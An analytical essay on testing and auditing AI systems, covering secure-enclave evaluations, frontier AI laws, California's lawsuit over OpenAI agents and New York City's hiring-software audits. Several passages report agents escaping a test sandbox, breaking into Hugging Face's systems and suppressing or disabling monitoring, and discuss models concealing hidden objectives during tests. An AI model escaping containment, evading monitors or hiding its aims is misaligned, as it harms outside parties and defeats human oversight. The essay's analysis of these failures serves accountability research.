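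Security and trade secrets justify some restrictions better than others. Security is a good reason to make evaluators work on site, as METR and Redwood did in the summer pilot, using computers that OpenAI owned and kept on its premises. It is a weaker reason to restrict which employees evaluators may question, because talking to the person who wrote the source code doesn't add much risk if the evaluator is already cleared to read it. Protecting trade secrets can justify removing details from a public report, but not concealing that they were removed.

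Some restrictions protect the evaluator. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them can prepare for them. They call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". A developer that runs the test on its own computers can normally read the questions. Running it on the evaluator's computers instead means giving the evaluator a copy of the model.

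The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, tried a way round this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Google and AVERI both approved the code that would run the test.
2. The hardware produced proof that it was running that code and nothing else, which is called attestation.
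3. AVERI's prompts and Google's weights entered a sealed part of Google's computers, called a secure enclave, in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the results and graded them.

The test kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini became public. The method lets two parties who don't trust each other run a test together, but their contract determines whether anyone else learns the result.

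An enclave is well suited to a fixed set of prompts. It is less useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance what code to run, and it can't replace an interview. Under Apollo's idea, the evaluator would read the secret records and publish only the conclusion. This would cover more kinds of evidence, but the public would have to trust the evaluator, so it is more important that the developer does not choose and pay that evaluator.

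### What government testers can do

Taxpayers fund AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which avoids the problem of who pays. A developer that dislikes their findings can't take its business elsewhere in the same way, and it risks more by offending a government than by offending a small non-profit. While OpenAI was presenting Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, AISI published its finding that the model had carried out unrequested attacks.

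Government testers can also work with secret information. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to know which of its answers are correct, and many of the correct answers are classified. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that frontier developers set up, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in such areas because developers may lack the data or expertise. Private evaluators generally lack them too, unless a government gives their staff security clearance. A government can also compare the results with what its intelligence agencies know about the people who might misuse a model, and pass a warning to power grid or hospital operators before anyone publishes it.

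Developers have sometimes given governments unusually deep access. OpenAI let AISI examine prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with versions of its models with some guardrails removed. AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse and switch off individual protections to see which ones stopped attacks. A tester who can only query the finished product can see that an attack failed, but not which safeguard stopped it or whether another would have stopped it too.

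Little of this access is inherently exclusive to governments, since OpenAI has also given private evaluators access to raw reasoning and to models without guardrails. But private evaluators can't replicate government testers' classified knowledge or their direct contact with ministers and security agencies.

Public funding also puts pressure on testers. Both governments want a successful AI industry, and both buy its products. A new minister can cut an institute's budget or change its purpose. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it a mission more concerned with standards and competitiveness. The public also has difficulty checking secret work, so a government that found a model dangerous and chose not to say so might never have to explain why.

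AISI and CAISI have mostly tested models through voluntary agreements with developers. They can ask for a model, more time with it, or records of its training, but a developer that refuses breaks no law unless another rule requires it to cooperate.

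## How the law attaches consequences to testing

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

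Laws can require developers to test their own models, publish the results or submit to outside checks. They can also punish false claims about safety and protect the people who do the testing. The main laws on frontier AI combine several of these measures, but none sets a test score that would keep a model off the market.

### What the main laws require

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these requirements. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model, with their test results and reasons for considering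 the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate its compliance another way.

California's SB 53 prescribes no particular test. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

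New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed legislation, SB 315.

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test its models, including adversarially, and reduce systemic risks | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
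| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report its risk assessments | The public, with summaries about internal use going to the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, but report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days | The public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

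For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum European fine would be €900 million. A $1 million fine in California would be negligible for the same company, so the state's publication requirements probably affect its conduct more than the penalty does.

SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, so a dispute under the law can depend on what the framework says and what the developer's tests found. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were only for models that can work by themselves over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. OpenAI based this conclusion on proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability, and on the judgement of its own experts. It has also said that it has no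 definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

If the matter came to court, the state would therefore have to argue about whether a stand-in test was good enough, and the company that wrote the framework also chose the test. SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones, because a judge can tell much more easily whether a company broke a promise to pause at a precise score than a promise to exercise "holistic judgment".

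### Outside checks and protection for testers

None of these laws requires anything like the unannounced repeat measurements that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. The European Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do the work, but it also lets developers go without independent testing when evaluators are scarce.

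Other lawmakers have tried to regulate auditors or to require audits of narrower systems, as New York City does for automated hiring tools. In California, AB 1405 as introduced proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The original version of the state's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. It would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which could affect whether companies want to test their models.

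SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The provision doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, which looks like a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI. It wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee who told METR that her team had skipped a test, although it would if she told the attorney general.

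The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. A voluntary promise can nevertheless have legal consequences, because a state can sue a company for deception if it falsely tells customers that it follows the accord. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on this kind of argument.

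### A test that harmed an outsider

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material to help them with the test. The agents were active inside the systems for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to such tests.

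The main model involved was running with reduced safeguards, as models often do when testers want to measure their full abilities. Testing this way puts outsiders who never agreed to take part at greater risk. A legal duty to test models adversarially will produce more such tests, so it needs to come with containment rules.

The frontier laws deal poorly with a model's escape from a test. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could argue at length about whether an escape from a hacking test qualifies.

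### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The legal bases named on the first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Both are much older than the laws on frontier AI.

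The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI said its experimental sessions were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. But the state claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

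The argument depends on whether a company described its testing accurately, not on whether the model was safe or what the agents were trying to do. A court can settle much of that from the developer's own records, so it is an easier question than whether a model has hidden aims. The hypothetical medical chatbot's 2% error rate doesn't violate any of the frontier laws, but advertising the chatbot as "clinically tested" could lead to the same kind of claim.

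The nuisance claim is about the testing itself. In California, a public nuisance harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory fouls a neighbourhood's air. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. This is a bolder claim because testing a dangerous model carefully has obvious social value, so the state will have to show that OpenAI's carelessness, rather than testing itself, created the danger.

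### OpenAI's reply and what remains unproven

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also denies obstructing the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

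The point about other labs has some merit as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. It is less useful as a legal defence, because if every lab has had this trouble, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. It also doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its own precautions inaccurately.

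Irreplaceable Education Fund and other non-profits published their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) four days before California sued OpenAI. It applies the same theory, under the same statute, to Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, and the state cites the gap as evidence that the company has been less open than it claims. OpenAI might answer that it was still investigating the others, or that they did not merit a public report.

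The state also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. An agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this alert, the two-hour delay would be the kind of difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did that the lawsuit is about.

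California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on any of them. The state will have to establish what OpenAI told the public, whether those statements were likely to mislead, and whether the warning signs before the attack were as clear at the time as they look now. NPR reports, however, that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

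### What the state could win

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

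The orders a judge could make may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees two possible benefits from the lawsuit. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could also produce a fuller account of what happened.

Discovery would give California access that METR and Apollo had to negotiate for, because a court can order OpenAI to produce its records and its staff to answer questions under oath. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. But the process is slow, and if the parties settle before trial, much of the evidence may never become public.

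Other authorities could act. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of the argument that a company isn't responsible when its agents do something nobody told them to do.

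Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on this section when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. Its main claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), is that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. That law forbids people to access a computer system, or cause someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

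Even with the autonomy defence banned, the plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company that didn't notice its agents' escape can say it knew nothing about it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that the company was aware of hundreds of agents running amok without proper safeguards. Internal monitoring records would be the best evidence either way. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer of these records, so it might be harder to prove what it knew.

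### When testing creates evidence against the tester

The same problem affects testing in general. Suppose the company measured the medical chatbot's 2% error rate and released it anyway, and a patient died after following a dangerous answer. Her family's lawyers can obtain the test report and argue that the company knew. A competitor that never tested its chatbot has no such report. If courts treat the competitor more leniently, developers will learn to test less, or to avoid writing down their worst findings.

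Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, shows how frank remarks about testing can end up in court. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state alleges OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also says OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". If this is true, the public has a strong interest in knowing it, but employees who read the lawsuit will probably speak more carefully about testing.

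California uses OpenAI's published safety work in a similar way. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that kept the same findings private would have given him less evidence to cite.

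Not testing also carries legal risk. Under negligence law, a company can be liable for what a reasonably careful company would have found out, as well as for what it knew, so a developer that sells an untested medical chatbot could still be sued. Legal risk discourages testing most where no law requires a test and it would be hard to show what a test would have found. Both conditions apply to much of the research on hidden aims and rare failures in AI systems, where developers' own curiosity also matters most.

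Lawmakers have several ways to reduce the problem, each with a cost:

- **Make the test compulsory.** If failing to test is itself a violation, as under Article 55, ignorance stops being an advantage. A developer can still choose an easy test, however, and a regulator has to know enough to object.
- **Protect repairs.** California's rules of evidence already prevent plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. A developer can therefore add monitoring without conceding that it should have had it earlier. The rule generally does not cover the investigation that led to the repair.
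- **Protect candid analysis.** In 2005 the US Congress made hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations privileged, so that lawyers usually can't use them in malpractice cases. The patient's original medical records remain available.
- **Report in confidence.** SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. Officials can read them, but journalists and outside researchers cannot request them.
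- **Reward certification.** SB 813 originally offered certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This gives companies a strong reason to be tested, and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The hospital model seems the most promising, especially if combined with a duty to test. Applied to AI, it would protect an evaluator's frank analysis of what went wrong but not the underlying logs and test results, so an injured patient could still find out that the company had measured a 2% error rate. Making certification a complete defence is the most dangerous option, because an incorrect test could deprive injured people of compensation. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this would happen more often if developers chose and paid their certifiers.

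### Whether laws ask for proof that tests can't give

Some researchers doubt that testing can support these laws even when everyone does it honestly. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and lacks catastrophic abilities. Current tests observe only what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that conceals its objective during tests.

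The "audit gap" is the difference between the access to an AI system that a law's evidence assumes and the access independent evaluators can get. Both are placed on a five-step scale: black-box, outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access, and then the powers of the state. The gap is rated green if evaluators have at least the access the law assumes, amber if they don't but special arrangements could provide it, and red if nobody has deployed the necessary access at scale.

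Seth and Sankarapu assessed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments in this way. They rated sixteen amber, including Article 55 and its Code of Practice. They rated three red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire for companies, got a partly green rating. Ordinary tests can support most of its claims, such as how well a system handles specified inputs. A United Nations resolution got no rating.

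The ratings are less reliable than they look in the table. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They refer to four red ratings, but their table contains three. They also say that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the Act provides for up to $1 million per violation.

A more basic problem is that the colours don't follow from the definition. Seth and Sankarapu give SB 53 and Article 55 the same access code, which means testing a model's behaviour and reading the developer's documents, yet they rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. If SB 53's evidence needs only that much access, and evaluators can often get it, the definition suggests a rating closer to green. They rate it red because they consider such access too weak to establish the absence of hidden objectives. That may be right, but it is a judgement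 about what evidence can prove, and the scale was supposed to measure access.

The laws also require less than the paper's title suggests. Article 55 requires developers to look for systemic risks and reduce them, and SB 53 requires them to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow their own plan. Both cover the danger that a model escapes control, but neither requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains. Customers and ministers may then wrongly take compliance to mean that a model has no hidden aims.

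Despite these objections, Seth and Sankarapu's central point holds, at least for the most serious claims. But testing can still be useful to regulators, who rarely need proof. The experiment on o3 suggested that a clean result can be useful evidence even if a model is aware of being tested. Seth and Sankarapu also say that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower and less serious claims.

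They want lawmakers to separate claims that ordinary tests can support from claims about hidden properties, and evaluators to try out evidence from inside models. In their proposed pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses requests for detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of evidence:

1. A probe that detects such requests from the model's internal activity.
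2. An experiment showing which parts of the model produce the refusal, because changing them makes refusals drop.
3. A comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent evaluator would repeat all three inside a secure enclave, compare the results with minimum scores set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the claim failed.

Internal evidence would also have limits. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flagged answers would be honest. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu think that parts of the pilot could work now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that secure enclaves can't yet handle the full set of experiments on models above about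 400 billion.

Developers of the largest models therefore couldn't comply with a law that required this evidence today. Seth and Sankarapu accept this and propose a voluntary pilot instead of a mandate. If the pilot fails, they propose that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

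## When testing replaces accountability

Customers and ministers who treat legal compliance as proof of safety are making a mistake that scholars of auditing described long before anyone audited an AI model. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that audits are often better at reassuring people than at informing them. By then, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

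Power argued that because an auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital, she checks whether the hospital has a system for monitoring its own work. This gives the hospital a reason to build a system that is easy to audit. Its managers may create an office that produces paperwork for the auditors while the surgeons carry on as before, which he called decoupling. Or the surgeons may favour whatever the auditors count and neglect the rest, which he called colonisation. Either way, the hospital can pass its audit without making patients any safer. After a scandal, people tend to blame the individual auditor and demand more audits, and few ask whether auditing works.

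The medical chatbot's developer could fail in either way. Its safety team might write an excellent system card that the product team ignores, or its engineers might tune the chatbot to the dosage test.

The "expectations gap" that Brundage and colleagues describe is a familiar problem in financial auditing. Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but many investors assume they have searched for every fraud and vouched for the company's future. Accounting researchers attribute the gap to three causes: readers expect more than any auditor could deliver, the standards require too little, or auditors fall short of the standards. Better explanations of audits can help only with the first cause. All three problems arose when New York City required employers to audit their hiring software.

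### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers who rely heavily on software to score or screen applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

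The auditor compares how often the software advances members of each group. If it advances 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum. This law would let an employer keep using software that scored 0.3, provided the employer published the figure. The theory was that applicants would make informed choices and companies would buy fairer software to protect their reputations.

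In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. About 95% of the employers had no visible audit report, but this doesn't show that they were breaking the law. An employer without a visible report may not use the kind of software the law covers, may not know about the law, may think its software falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have notified applicants by email, put the report somewhere obscure, or withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a violation from a case that the law doesn't cover.

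The uncertainty comes from the law's definition, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same product while the law covers only one of them, and outsiders can't see how managers use the scores. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying.

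An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination under federal law. A lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), though the law is unclear about whether each applicant counts as a separate violation.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Auditors have an interest in making audits sound necessary, but clients withholding unfavorable audits could explain why so few published ratios were that low.

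### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits published up to early November 2024, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because if 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and scattered at random, an audit that lists 30 ratios has about an even chance of including one. Some employers clearly published unflattering figures, but neither study can show how many others withheld theirs.

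Gerchick and colleagues also examined how auditors had produced the figures.

| What a reader might assume | What the rules allowed or the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The audit covers this employer's applicants | Employers could pool their data, so an audit might include few or none of this employer's applicants |
| The scores come from real applicants | 16% of audit reports used "test data", which in some cases meant randomly generated scores |
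| Every applicant counts | 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants |
| Every group counts | Auditors could leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data |
| The software met a standard | The law sets no pass mark |

The exercise is meaningless if applicants' scores are random, because about half of each group will then score above the median and every ratio between groups will be close to 1, however biased the real software is.

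Missing data is a less obvious problem. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

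People made confident claims despite these flaws. When the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

The standards were loose enough to allow this. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

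Demographic bias is comparatively easy to measure. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that tests can rule out hidden objectives, but they list bias among the claims that ordinary behavioural tests can support. The failures in New York were therefore caused less by the limits of testing than by the rules on what to count and publish, and by a regulator that rarely checked.

### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers, so the law does give them a forum to answer to. But the department relied on complaints, and applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers the software that rejected them. They also cannot sue under the law.

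The New York State Comptroller reviewed a New York City department's enforcement of the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

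The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. This is a law firm's warning to its clients about what may happen, so it is weak evidence that employers have been penalized for breaking Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees.

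Illinois has taken a different approach. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, the state's civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in covered employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. An employer can't meet that duty by publishing a bad ratio and continuing to use the AI. Someone still has to measure the effect, so Illinois needs good tests at least as much as New York does.

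Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 may do the most good by making employers stop and discuss what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This changed how the employer hires, but it may not have made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias.

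### Audit washing and safetywashing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a US policy organisation. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", describes an inadequate audit that makes a system look trustworthy or hides its problems. They recommended asking who carries out an audit and why, what it covers, and which standards it uses. An employer can benefit from audit washing without being dishonest, because it may have bought the software and the audit in good faith and be as misled as its applicants.

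Safety benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They took dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score per model, using a standard statistical technique called principal component analysis. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

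The correlation between scores and general capability was about 0.8 for well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was much weaker for some other tests, including one of social bias, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer could therefore report progress on truthfulness or ethics by training a larger model, with no separate work on safety. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as advances in safety.

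A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If the medical chatbot makes fewer dosage errors because the underlying model has more knowledge, patients are better off. The correlation is a problem when a developer cites the score as evidence about something that doesn't improve with knowledge, such as whether the model stays within its instructions. In AISI's tests, performance on this got worse across three successive OpenAI models. The correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, so researchers would have to recalculate them for current models and benchmarks.

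### Whose harm gets tested

Whoever writes a test decides which harms it can detect. New York's audits cover race and sex but not age, disability or religion. Yet the first US settlement over discriminatory hiring software was about age. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. Software like that could get a perfect score in a New York audit if it rejected older people of every race and sex at the same rate.

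The rule on small groups has a similar effect. In the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omissions concerned Indigenous people. This is statistically reasonable, because with only five applicants in a group, one more success raises its selection rate by 20 percentage points. But the audits then contain the least information about some of the people most at risk of discrimination. Auditors could combine several years of data or investigate individual cases instead.

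A comparison between groups can also miss software that fails everyone. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competence. If the app judges everyone equally badly, its impact ratios will still look excellent.

Chatbot developers face the same kind of choice. Weidinger and colleagues note that filters for toxic language can disproportionately remove content from some groups. A developer that measures only how much toxic text its filter catches will record an improvement each time the filter gets stricter, even if it also blocks more harmless messages from those groups. To notice this, the developer would have to count the harmless messages the filter blocks and identify who wrote them.

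### What a test can't give the person harmed

Even a well-designed audit describes groups, so it can't explain an individual decision. A woman rejected by the software can learn from an impact ratio of 0.8 that women did worse than men, but not why it rejected her or whether a man with the same CV would have got through. US law gives people who are refused a loan a right to specific reasons, but Local Law 144 gives job applicants no such right. It also doesn't require employers to offer a human reviewer, although another law may, for example when an applicant has a disability.

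A patient who took a dangerous dose on the medical chatbot's advice is in a similar position. The 2% error rate shows that such errors happen, but she also needs a record of her conversation, someone at the company who must respond to her complaint, and compensation if the company was at fault. A developer could improve its tests for years without providing any of these, although the test results might help her in court.

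### Which audits lead to change

In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They found that only some achieved the intended accountability. Success depended on the institutions around an audit as well as on its design and methods.

One of the best-known successes of AI testing came from outsiders. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found that it made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They named the three companies responsible. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but two companies that the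 first study had not covered made many.

The comparison suggests that public criticism made a difference even without a regulator, though it wasn't a randomised experiment and the three companies may have been planning improvements anyway. Unlike New York's employers, the companies had not chosen their testers and could not withhold the results. Buolamwini and Gebru had also decided for themselves whose treatment to measure.

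### The case for imperfect tests

Defenders of testing can fairly reply to Power that no forum can judge what it can't see. The comptroller could find problems in the 32 companies' audits only because the companies had published them. Gerchick and colleagues discovered the random scores the same way. Without Local Law 144, the public would know less about hiring software, and critics would have much less evidence that the audits were poor.

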